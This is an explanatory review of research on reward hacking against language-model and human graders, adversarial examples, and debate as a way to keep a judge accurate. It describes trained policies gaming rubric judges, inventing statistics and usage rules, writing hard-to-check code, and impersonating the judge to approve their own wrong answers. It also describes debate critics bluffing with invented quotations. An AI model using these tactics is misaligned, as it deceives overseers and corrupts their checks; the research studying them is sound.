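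Most of the wrongly credited answers came close to meeting the criterion. In 36% of about 53,000 cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer merely implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. These proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. The policies seem to have induced more of the errors that were already common, without discovering new kinds.

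The strong judge here is the same model that Liu and colleagues' policies fooled almost completely. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that a refusal would meet almost none of the criteria in a list of medical facts.

Even with the strong judge, the rubrics rewarded answers that the panel considered worse when it graded without them. On medical questions, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

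About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on errors to avoid or claims to verify. It is much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as a correlation and did not test whether different weights would prevent it, and they ran each configuration only once. Their reference standard is a panel of three models that agrees with human experts about as well as the experts agree with each other, but all three models could make the same mistakes.

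### Which biases do policies discover?

In those experiments, nobody knew the judge's errors in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted errors themselves. They added 0.5 to a rubric judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature in the answer. The feature was certain words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a particular layout. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each feature on two tasks, instruction following and medical questions, which made eight combinations.

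The policy exploited the planted bias in six of them. It never exploited the blessings in instruction following or the layout in medical questions, perhaps because the model rarely produced these by chance. The table shows the training step at which each of the other exploits clearly emerged, which varied widely. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means it was equally common in both.

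| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Policies were slower to find features that tended to appear in bad answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for real quality initially makes such features rarer, so the policy has fewer chances to discover that they increase the reward. Six runs with one small model are not enough to establish this firmly, but the pattern also held when they changed the size of the bonus.

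How quickly an exploit spread after its discovery seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce the feature. When the team directly asked the model for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and every other feature at least 95% of the time. The layout was also the only exploit that spread slowly.

An exploit that costs the model nothing can take over very suddenly. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes a run in which GPT-4o graded a small model's answers to factual questions. For about 400 steps, the model's judged accuracy on a separate test stayed near 5%. Within a few hundred more steps it was around 95%. The model had learned to present its answers with headings, bullet points and sections of supposed context, and GPT-4o accepted many wrong ones even though it had the correct answer in its prompt. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of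 training, it accepted 31% of the answers, although only 7% contained the correct one. (The post doesn't explain why 31% is so far below the peak.)

To test whether layout was the cause, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat the untrained model's answers without changing their content. The judged accuracy of those answers rose from 5% to 17%. GPT-4o may also have corrected some answers, so layout may not explain the whole increase. This happened in only one of 16 runs, and it did not recur after Su switched to a much shorter grading prompt.

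General benchmarks don't reliably reveal such habits. One of the policies that Wang and colleagues trained to praise itself scored lower than a policy trained without the bias on a test of instruction following (23.7 against 33.3), but higher on Arena-Hard, which a language model judges (10.5 against 8.5). A monitoring agent that saw only the prompts, rubrics, outputs and overall scores did detect all six exploits by comparing outputs from early and late in training.

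### When people do the grading

People might be harder to fool than models, or at least fooled by different things. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and one to write programs. They asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers to 250 questions per task. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

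These people took no part in the training. For question answering, the reward came from one of two models fitted to human judgments. For programming, a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests for the problem, since a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. The experiment therefore measured whether exploits of these stand-ins for human graders also work on people.

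| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model did not get noticeably better at the task in any of the three cases. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them more, but made more mistakes. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

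This study has been influential, but part of it has not held up. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the reward models for question answering were never given the passage. The policy was given only the first 482 tokens of passages that average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, this was too little to determine the answer in over 85% of cases. When a policy lacks the information to answer correctly and its reward model can't check the answer, training can teach it little except how to sound right.

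They repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they trained the newer model on cut passages, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling as it had in the original setup. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain with the other reward model.

The original team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They defended withholding the passage as realistic for people who lack the time to check a long text, and said that many developers also cut off long inputs. That may be true, but the 2024 paper didn't mention either condition and presented its setup as standard practice. The question-answering results are better read as showing what happens when neither the policy nor the grader has enough information.

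The programming results are sounder. Training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and question only how much these experiments show about ordinary training.

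### Four kinds of learned behaviour

Apart from the near misses on rubrics, where the error is largely the judge's misreading, most of the exploits in these studies fall into four kinds. The kinds differ mainly in what a grader would need in order to notice them.

Surface style covers layout, favoured words and a pleasant tone. Changing it doesn't change the content, so a grader can detect it by comparing the answer with a plainer version, or with a reference answer where one exists.

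False authority means citing support that doesn't exist, such as the invented usage rules. Wen and colleagues found made-up statistics and quotations in their trained model's arguments for wrong answers. The model had invented evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. After training, the invented evidence was convincing enough that one reader gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Detecting false authority requires access to the real source.

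Some outputs contain text aimed at the grader, such as praise for the answer, an announcement that the answer has ended, or requirements added to the user's request. This works only when the judge can't reliably tell the text it is grading from its instructions. A person who had asked for an essay would be very unlikely to give full marks to a refusal because it included a claim to be correct.

The last kind is content that is hard to check. In Wen and colleagues' study, wrong programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow than those written before it. The students could no longer follow the logic, so they relied on running their own tests. In one example, a program passed all of the student's tests but only 27% of the problem's full test set. A program written for the same problem before training passed 58% of the full set but failed the first test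 a student tried, and its clear structure made the error easy to find. This is the closest of the four kinds to obfuscation, although a student with more time or better tests might still have found the flaw.

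## Do adversarial examples carry over from images to arguments in words?

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, a change too faint to see makes an image classifier label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. If all learned judges have such weaknesses, a judge of debates presumably does too. But the third premise requires that these weaknesses carry over to arguments in words, and whether they do depends partly on why faint changes to images work.

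### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation. Take a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight w and adds up the results. If nobody may change any input by more than ε, the score can shift by at most

ε · Σ|w|

An attacker shifts the output most by slightly raising every input with a positive weight and slightly lowering every input with a negative one. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though each change stays just as small.

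A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The score can then shift by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a panda, a drop of that size lowers the classifier's confidence from 95% to 5%.

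Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing, because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights have an absolute value of 0.01, the typical shift is 0.01/255 × √150,528, or 0.015, which is almost 400 times smaller than the shift from an adversarial change. Small harmful changes to an ordinary photograph can therefore exist without anyone ever finding one by accident.

Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. They chose the direction in which to change each input using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the network's error changes with that input. One network misclassified 89.4% of images of handwritten digits altered this way, with a much larger ε of 0.25. The error rate fell to 17.9% when they included altered images in training. Adding random noise to the training images instead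 left it at 86% or more.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this explanation on networks whose output is made up of many linear pieces. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its altered version should lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Small changes might still add up in roughly the way Goodfellow and colleagues described, but linearity can't be the whole explanation.

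### Patterns that are real but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a rival account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that classifiers rely on patterns that do predict the right label, but that people can't see and a tiny change to the image can reverse. They call a pattern useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst small change to each image. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor a visible feature, such as ears, over an equally predictive pattern that is fragile.

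They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object. For each training picture, they picked a class at random and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then gave the picture that label, so most of the new labels looked wrong to a person. A new classifier trained only on these pictures was still right on 63.3% of normal test pictures, where guessing would give 10%. In a harsher version, all pictures of one class got the same wrong label, so the visible patterns consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and accuracy was still 43.7%. The new classifier could not have learned to recognize normal pictures from the alterations if they had been meaningless glitches in the first classifier.

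This account also explains why an altered image that fools one network often fools others. Networks trained on similar data tend to pick up the same fragile patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples have other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) compared the types in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They made altered images that fooled one network but not others of the same design. Flipping, cropping, rotating or recolouring these images, as is common in training, restored the network's correct label in about 86% of cases. Images from a standard attack kept their wrong label 95% of the time after the same changes. Crawford and colleagues call the images that fooled only one network "adversarial bugs", and think there is a continuum between the two types.

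Gorton and Lewis (2025) say in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile patterns are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns are useful features at all. Gorton and Lewis think the main cause may be that networks represent more features than they have room to keep apart.

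For judges of text, the idea of fragile patterns seems more relevant than the linear account. In ordinary writing, a detailed, well-organized answer that cites sources is probably right more often than a vague one, so it makes sense for a judge that learns from ordinary writing to reward detail, organization and citations. But a policy can learn to add all three to a wrong answer, inventing the sources. The learned layouts and made-up rules in the grader experiments fit this description.

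If the analogy holds, rewording the argument or replacing the judge should remove an exploit that depends on a quirk of one judge, but not one that depends on a pattern most judges have learned. Liu and colleagues seem to have found both types, since only some of their policies' exploits also fooled the gold judge.

### What changes when the input is text

There are four obvious reasons to doubt that we can learn much about arguments from attacks on images. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can change a pixel's value by 1/255. They also can't follow a gradient from the judge's verdict back through a sentence, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with pixels. Changing words tends to change the meaning or make the text read oddly. And in a debate, an opponent can point out the odd wording.

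The lack of tiny steps matters less than it seems, because a text offers many choices even when its meaning is fixed. Suppose an argument has 20 places where any of five wordings would do. That gives 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, versions of the same argument. Suppose also that in each place the judge slightly favours one of the wordings, which adds 0.1 to the log-odds that it accepts the argument. One favoured wording raises a 50% chance of acceptance only to 52.5%, but all 20 together raise it to 88%. This is the linear account again, with 20 large steps instead of 150,528 tiny ones. (The numbers are made up, and a good judge might have much weaker preferences.)

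The players in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment couldn't make tiny changes to the pixels either. They could only choose which real pixels to reveal, but the liar still won some games.

As for gradients, reinforcement learning doesn't need them to pass through the text. If a policy writes the text y with probability π(y) and receives the reward R(y), the gradient of its average reward is

E[ R(y) · ∇ log π(y) ]

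where E is the average over texts that the policy writes. The only thing to differentiate is the policy's own log-probability, which the developer can compute. The judge just supplies the number R(y), so it could equally well be a person. The players in the digit experiment also used only the judge's scores, trying out 10,000 continuations before each move.

A search that uses only scores is less efficient, but it doesn't have to try all 9.5 × 10^13 versions. Suppose scores vary between versions with a standard deviation of 1, for reasons unrelated to the 20 choices. With n random versions, we can estimate the advantage of one wording over the other four with a standard error of about 2.5/√n. At n = 2,500 this is 0.05, so an advantage of 0.1 begins to be detectable. Every version tests all 20 places at once, so we can use roughly the same 2,500 versions to compare the wordings in every place.

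This works only because the judge's preferences are additive. If only one exact combination fooled the judge and nothing else came close, 10 billion random attempts would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

The objection that changing words alters the meaning or makes the text read oddly applies mainly to someone who has to alter an existing text. An attack on an image classifier starts from a given picture and has to leave it recognizable, but a proposer writes its own argument and can use any wording that persuades the judge.

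A penalty on KL divergence limits how strange the text can become, and the limit is severe for gibberish. Kwa and colleagues found high-scoring token sequences, but using the best one in 1% of answers would have added 13 nats of KL divergence. This implies that the original model would have written it with a probability of around e^−1300, so a policy that always used it would be about 1,300 nats from the original model.

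Persuasive phrasing moves the policy much less far from the original model than gibberish does. If the original model uses all five wordings equally often, always choosing the favoured one in all 20 places moves the policy by 20 × log 5, or 32 nats. Choosing it 60% of the time instead of 20% moves it by only about 8 nats. Reinforcement learning often moves a policy further than this, so the penalty would rule out the gibberish but might well allow the persuasive phrasing.

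Irving and colleagues expected that a debater who tried to manipulate the judge would lose once the opponent pointed it out. This is plausible for a trick like a made-up usage rule, which the opponent can name and the judge can then ignore. It is less plausible for a judge's slight preference between synonyms, because each sentence reads normally, the opponent may not know the preference exists, and a frozen judge may keep it even after the opponent explains it. However, the opponent can also use the favoured wordings, and if the preference helps both debaters equally, it won't decide who wins.

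### Evidence from text attacks

Researchers have known for years that inserting or replacing a few words can change a language model's output, and that some of these changes also work on other models. The readable exploits that policies learned by training against graders matter more for debate, and Liu and colleagues' results with GPT-4.1 showed that some of those transfer too.

A judge's robustness depends heavily on its task. In the grader experiments, gpt-oss-120b was much harder to exploit when it checked answers against lists of facts than when it graded open-ended requests. Asking a judge narrow questions with checkable answers may therefore matter as much as choosing a stronger model. We can't tell from these results how often the best models of late 2026 would make such mistakes.

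### Do people share these weaknesses?

The learned judge in debate is supposed to stand in for a person. Having people check a sample of its verdicts would reveal exploits that work only on models, but it might miss exploits that also work on people.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures that had been altered to fool ten networks at once. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, and people had to choose between two options, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes than with the original pictures. Most of them also made more mistakes than with pictures to which the researchers had added the same alteration upside down. This suggests that the pattern itself misled them, not just the loss of image quality. Given unlimited time, people generally still saw the original object.

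A later paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), found a small effect even without time pressure. The researchers showed people two nearly identical versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, often when the picture showed something else. People chose the version that the networks scored as more cat-like roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. This bias is reliable but much weaker than mistaking one object for another.

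Other results conflict on how much people and machines have in common. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people's agreement with the machines' labels fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answer options. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict the label a machine will give such an image. This ability is different from being fooled by the image, and closer to the skill a critic would need to anticipate a judge's mistakes.

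*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports the most worrying result. Small changes to images strongly disrupted people's judgments when they were designed with attack-resistant networks, but hardly affected people when they were designed with ordinary ones. Perhaps when a model has fewer weaknesses, people are more likely to share those that remain. If the same were true of text, making a judge more robust would leave fewer exploits, but human checkers would find the remaining ones harder to notice.

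None of these experiments involved reading an argument, and people's known weaknesses in judging arguments are different. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion rather than by whether it is valid. This resembles a fragile pattern, since arguments for absurd conclusions usually contain a mistake. But a debater can exploit it by defending whatever false answer the judge already finds plausible. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges or giving better judges more weight. The results from programming students in Wen and colleagues' study are better evidence that learned exploits can work on people, but the students had no critic to help them.

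Irving and colleagues also considered whether a very capable system could talk a human judge into doing something dangerous. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to be enough, so keeping statements short would force an attacker to use many of them, and the opponent could object in between. In an early online discussion of the proposal, one commenter objected that this works only if the opponent knows about the same vulnerability, recognizes the attempt, and convinces the judge before the attack takes effect. The weakness might also affect only some questions, so nobody would see one debater suddenly winning every game. For instance, a judge prone to conspiracy theories might be easy to mislead about history but not about mathematics.

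One of the proposal's authors answered that he was not convinced debate would defend against this kind of attack. He still thought short statements would help, but not that they would solve the problem. As the commenter had pointed out, they also have the drawback of favouring answers with short arguments.

### Existing, findable and found

An exploit exists if some text would make the judge give the wrong verdict. It is findable if someone looking for it could find it with a realistic amount of computing. Ordinary training finds it only if the policy happens to write something like it and gets more reward for it often enough to learn to write it regularly.

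An exploit can exist without a policy ever finding it in training. Kwa and colleagues used a dedicated search to find token sequences that earn high reward, but a policy that starts with a probability of e^−1300 of writing one will never be rewarded for it. In a less extreme case, Wang and colleagues planted a reward bonus for blessings. Their model never discovered the bonus in instruction following, although it could easily write blessings when asked.

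The 20 wordings are somewhere in between. Someone who wanted to fool the judge on one question could have it score 2,500 versions of one argument. Ordinary training makes far fewer attempts per question. Liu and colleagues' policies, for example, wrote eight answers to each request. With so few attempts, a policy can't learn which synonym the judge favours in one particular argument about water pipes, but it can learn that the judge favours a confident tone, because evidence of that preference accumulates across many questions.

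Adversarial images are therefore weak evidence about what a debater would learn. They show that a model can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still make errors on inputs very close to them, but the attacks typically use gradients and a separate search for each image. The experiments with reward models and language-model graders are better evidence for the third premise, because the policies found exploits in words using only samples and scores. Most of these exploits were general habits, such as a style or a false claim of authority, that worked on many questions.

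## What happens when two debaters are trained against a fixed judge?

A policy that faces a learned judge alone only has to find an answer that the judge scores highly. If J(a) is the judge's score for answer a, training pushes the policy towards

max over a of J(a)

and any error that gives a wrong answer a high score is worth exploiting. In a debate, the judge also reads a critique c, so the score becomes J(a, c). The critic earns more the lower this score is, and it sees the answer before it writes. The best answer for the proposer is therefore the one that scores highest after the most damaging critique:

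max over a of min over c of J(a, c)

An error in the judge can still help the proposer, but only if no critique the critic could write would cancel it.

### A toy example

Suppose the proposer can give either a true answer or a false one that sounds better. The table shows made-up probabilities that the judge accepts each.

| What the judge reads | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.70 | 0.90 |
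| The answer and a sound critique | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| The answer and an overheated critique | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| The answer and a critique, when no critic can find the flaw | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Without an opponent, the proposer gets more reward for the false answer and learns to give it. A sound critique reverses this because the false answer contains a real mistake that an opponent can point out.

In the third row, the critic attacks every answer in alarming terms, whether or not it has found anything wrong. The judge now rejects the true answer four times out of five. Training still favors overheated critiques over sound ones, because they lower the scores of both true and false answers further. But the proposer still has reason to give the true answer, which scores higher than the false one, at 0.20 compared with 0.10.

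The overheated critiques do slow the proposer's learning, because they shrink the true answer's advantage from 0.30 to 0.10. If every verdict is an independent yes-or-no vote, the proposer needs five times as many votes to detect the smaller difference equally reliably. If the critiques lowered both scores to zero, the proposer would learn nothing. If they lowered the true answer's score below the false one's, it would learn to give the false answer.

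The last row represents an obfuscated argument. The critic can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, which barely lowers the false answer's score, so the false answer wins by 0.85 to 0.60. An overheated critique might lower that score too, but not necessarily below the true answer's. An opponent protects the judge only against flaws that some critique can expose.

Real training only approximates this objective, since the proposer faces only the critiques the current critic writes. The critic also has to be trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that two already misaligned models could easily cooperate to fool the judge. They rely on starting with models that don't cooperate this way, and on training that rewards each debater for beating the other.

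### An early experiment with trained debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to argue about short stories that the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. One debater was assigned the true answer to defend, and the other a false one. After training, the judge picked the right answer about 4 percentage points more often. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such improvement.

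The debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time in real debates and 75% of the time when it read speeches for both answers, each written without seeing the other side's arguments. Arnesen and colleagues warned that stronger models might still find obfuscated arguments. Because one debater always had to defend the false answer, the experiment could not show whether a proposer who is free to choose an answer learns to give true ones.

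### Training Gemini models to debate

In August 2026, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, with colleagues at Google DeepMind, published an experiment in which the proposer does choose. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters, with a different prompt for each. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team kept frozen. When the judge solved the problems itself, it got about 66% right. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The team wanted the debaters to be stronger than the judge because they expect developers to use current models to supervise the training of stronger successors.

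The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, and each had one correct final answer. The team used these answers only for measurement, except in one comparison run that rewarded correctness directly.

In each game, the proposer reasons privately and then writes a solution. The critic reads the solution, also reasons privately, and writes a critique. The critique is limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic loses reward if it goes over. The judge reads the solution and the critique and decides whether the final answer is correct. It is told to ignore persuasive language and warned that the critic is supposed to find flaws even in correct solutions.

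The team samples eight verdicts per game. The proposer receives the share r of verdicts in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r. If six verdicts favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. To find out which moves work, the training procedure picks one turn at random, samples several versions of it and plays the game to the end from each. About half of the training therefore goes into the proposer's solutions and half into the critiques.

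### Measuring whether the judge still works

A judge's accuracy can hide reward hacking. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, which makes it 85% accurate. If the policy later learns to fool the judge, and the judge then accepts 69 of the correct solutions and 27 of the wrong ones, it is still 72% accurate even though it accepts almost everything.

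Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. In the example, the MCC falls from 0.63 to 0.20. The team defines reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training, which covers both a proposer that gets wrong answers accepted and a critic that gets correct answers rejected.

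### Debate kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer

The lone policy's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on held-out problems rose briefly and then fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. In debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy took longer to peak but then stayed at that level.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Lone policy, rewarded by the judge | 0.726 |
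| Debate, rewarded by the judge | 0.747 |
| Lone policy, rewarded for correct answers | 0.773 |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's reward and the true one. The team thinks it matters less that accuracy peaked higher than that it didn't fall afterwards. On a task without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training at that point.

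The size of the improvement is uncertain. There were three runs of the lone policy, four debate runs with slightly different settings and only one run with the true reward. The team calculated a 99.87% chance that debate has the higher peak, but they say this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated answers to the same question as independent. The 45% share also depends heavily on the single true-reward run. If that run's peak were at the lower end of the reported interval (0.7585), the share would be about two thirds.

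The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, to keep training stable, and spent only half of each batch on the proposer's solutions. The proposer was therefore under less optimization pressure at each step, which alone would delay reward hacking. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because just slowing training should postpone the peak without raising it, and the debaters also seem to have stopped improving well before the end. In matches between earlier and later versions of the two debaters, the critic made clear progress for roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer for about the first 40%. Training a lone policy at the lower rate would separate the effect of slower training from the effect of debate.

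### What the lone policy learned

The lone policy learned to impersonate the judge or the critic in its solutions, even though no critic was taking part. It added commentary approving the solution before the real judge had assessed it. This commentary appeared in about 90% of its outputs when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The policy also used authoritative language, relied on unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

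One of the policy's wrong solutions was for a puzzle about a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. Nine letters arrive during the day in numerical order, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The policy counted the 2^7 = 128 subsets of the first seven letters that could still be in the pile and assumed that letter 9 always comes next. It then repeatedly wrote, in the voices of the critic and the judge, that this answer was correct, and the actual judge accepted it.

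But the secretary may already have typed letter 9 before lunch, or letter 9 may arrive after some of the others have been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing over all subsets of those seven gives 704. A competent critic could explain this mistake in two sentences, so the argument exploited the judge but was not obfuscated.

In debate, the proposer dropped the impersonation, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared problems flawed. The critic often pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped. In one late game, the proposer had to find the minimum of an expression and evaluated it at a boundary that the variables could not reach. The critic said so within its 100 words, and the judge correctly rejected the answer.

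Other critiques were quibbles, for example about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. Some runs instructed it to assess solutions honestly and confirm correct ones, and others to present the strongest case against them. The critic behaved the same way in both, because it was rewarded only for rejections.

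### Why exploits generalize so easily

When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the lone policy's reward rose faster. The policy that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. This gap was much smaller for policies that learned from the judge. The team concludes that skill at convincing a judge, including by hacking it, generalizes more easily than skill at mathematics. A policy may need different mathematics for each problem but may be able to exploit the same weakness in the judge on all of them.

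This supports the distinction between one-off errors and reusable habits. A proposer can add the same false claim that the judge is already satisfied to any solution. An obfuscated argument is less obviously reusable, since the proposer would have to construct a new one for each question.

### Alternatives that didn't work

The team also tried to protect the judge without training an opponent. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking, because its preferences depended on more than correctness. (This was a preliminary test, without a separate set of validation problems.)

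Another variant required the proposer to split its solution into short numbered steps so that the judge could check each one separately. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in the ordinary single-policy runs. The team suspects that the formatting left the proposer less capacity for the mathematics. The judge could not ask for support for a step, and no critic pointed out weak steps, so this result is only limited evidence about debates over subclaims.

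Preliminary debates that allowed draws, or used a frozen model as the critic, did about as well as the lone policy, or worse. Brown-Cohen and Kenton conclude that the critic must learn alongside the proposer, though some experiments with unoptimized critics suggest it need not.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

A judge that can solve a problem on its own can ignore a misleading critique. To make the judge rely more on the debaters, the team turned off its private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The policy trained without a critic then hacked the judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline in MCC, and letting the proposer answer the critique slowed it further. The three setups ranked in the same order on accuracy.

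With the rebuttal, training against the weakened judge produced almost the same proposer accuracy as training against the normal judge without one. In preliminary tests, the rebuttal did not help the normal judge, probably because its verdicts already stayed reliable without it. The weakened judge's MCC was lower throughout but declined at a similar rate, which suggests that the rate of decline may matter more for training than the starting level.

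The debates themselves were less encouraging, because the critic mostly bluffed against the weakened judge. It invented quotations from the proposer or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. When the proposer was given a rebuttal, it responded with capital letters and accusations of its own, but the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did when there was no rebuttal.

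A rebuttal adds another maximization to the objective, because the proposer now chooses its reply b after reading the critique:

max over a of min over c of max over b of J(a, c, b)

Giving the proposer an extra turn to reply could help against bluffing. If a critique quotes words the proposer never wrote, the proposer can say so, and the judge can check the solution. A reply helps much less against a critique that identifies a real mistake. The extra turn should therefore raise the scores of true answers more than those of false ones, unless the proposer can persuade the judge that a critique of a real mistake is also a bluff.

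### Debaters with instructions to mislead

In other runs, the team told the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide a subtle mistake in an otherwise rigorous solution. Its first attempts were crude. It drew conclusions that its own calculations didn't support, and in one case it wrote in its visible solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer.

During training, the proposer gradually ignored its instructions and solved the problems instead of getting better at deception. Its peak accuracy came close to that of proposers with normal prompts. The same thing happened without an opponent, although the lone policy later began to hack the judge as usual. According to the team, the proposer switched to solving the problems because that was an easier way to win than defending a mistake.

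They also told the critic to steer the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer still became about as accurate as in ordinary debates with that judge.

The team describes this as a relatively mild test because it only covers prompted misbehaviour. The result also depends on the model being able to learn to solve the problems. If it can't find the true answer, a hidden mistake may be rewarded at least as well as any honest alternative.

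### When the critic fools the judge

The word limit on critiques proved essential. In preliminary runs without it, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, although accuracy remained stable.

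They think that with current models and protocols, debate training will end in judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the debaters. This is partly because the critic can adapt its critique to the solution, whereas the proposer must write a solution that will withstand any critique. Up to a point this asymmetry is useful, since it forces the proposer to make an overwhelming case. They don't mind a critic that argues against every solution, but their critics relied too much on capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws.

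Another team encountered a similar problem in 2026 with smaller, open models, in an experiment that Brown-Cohen and Kenton discuss as concurrent work. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from MATH, an older collection of competition questions. In the shorter version, the judge decided after a proposal and a critique. In the longer one, the proposer could reply to the critique, and the critic then spoke last.

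The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, the proposer in both versions of debate ended up more accurate than a lone policy but less accurate than a policy trained on true answers. In the longer version, though, the judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals.

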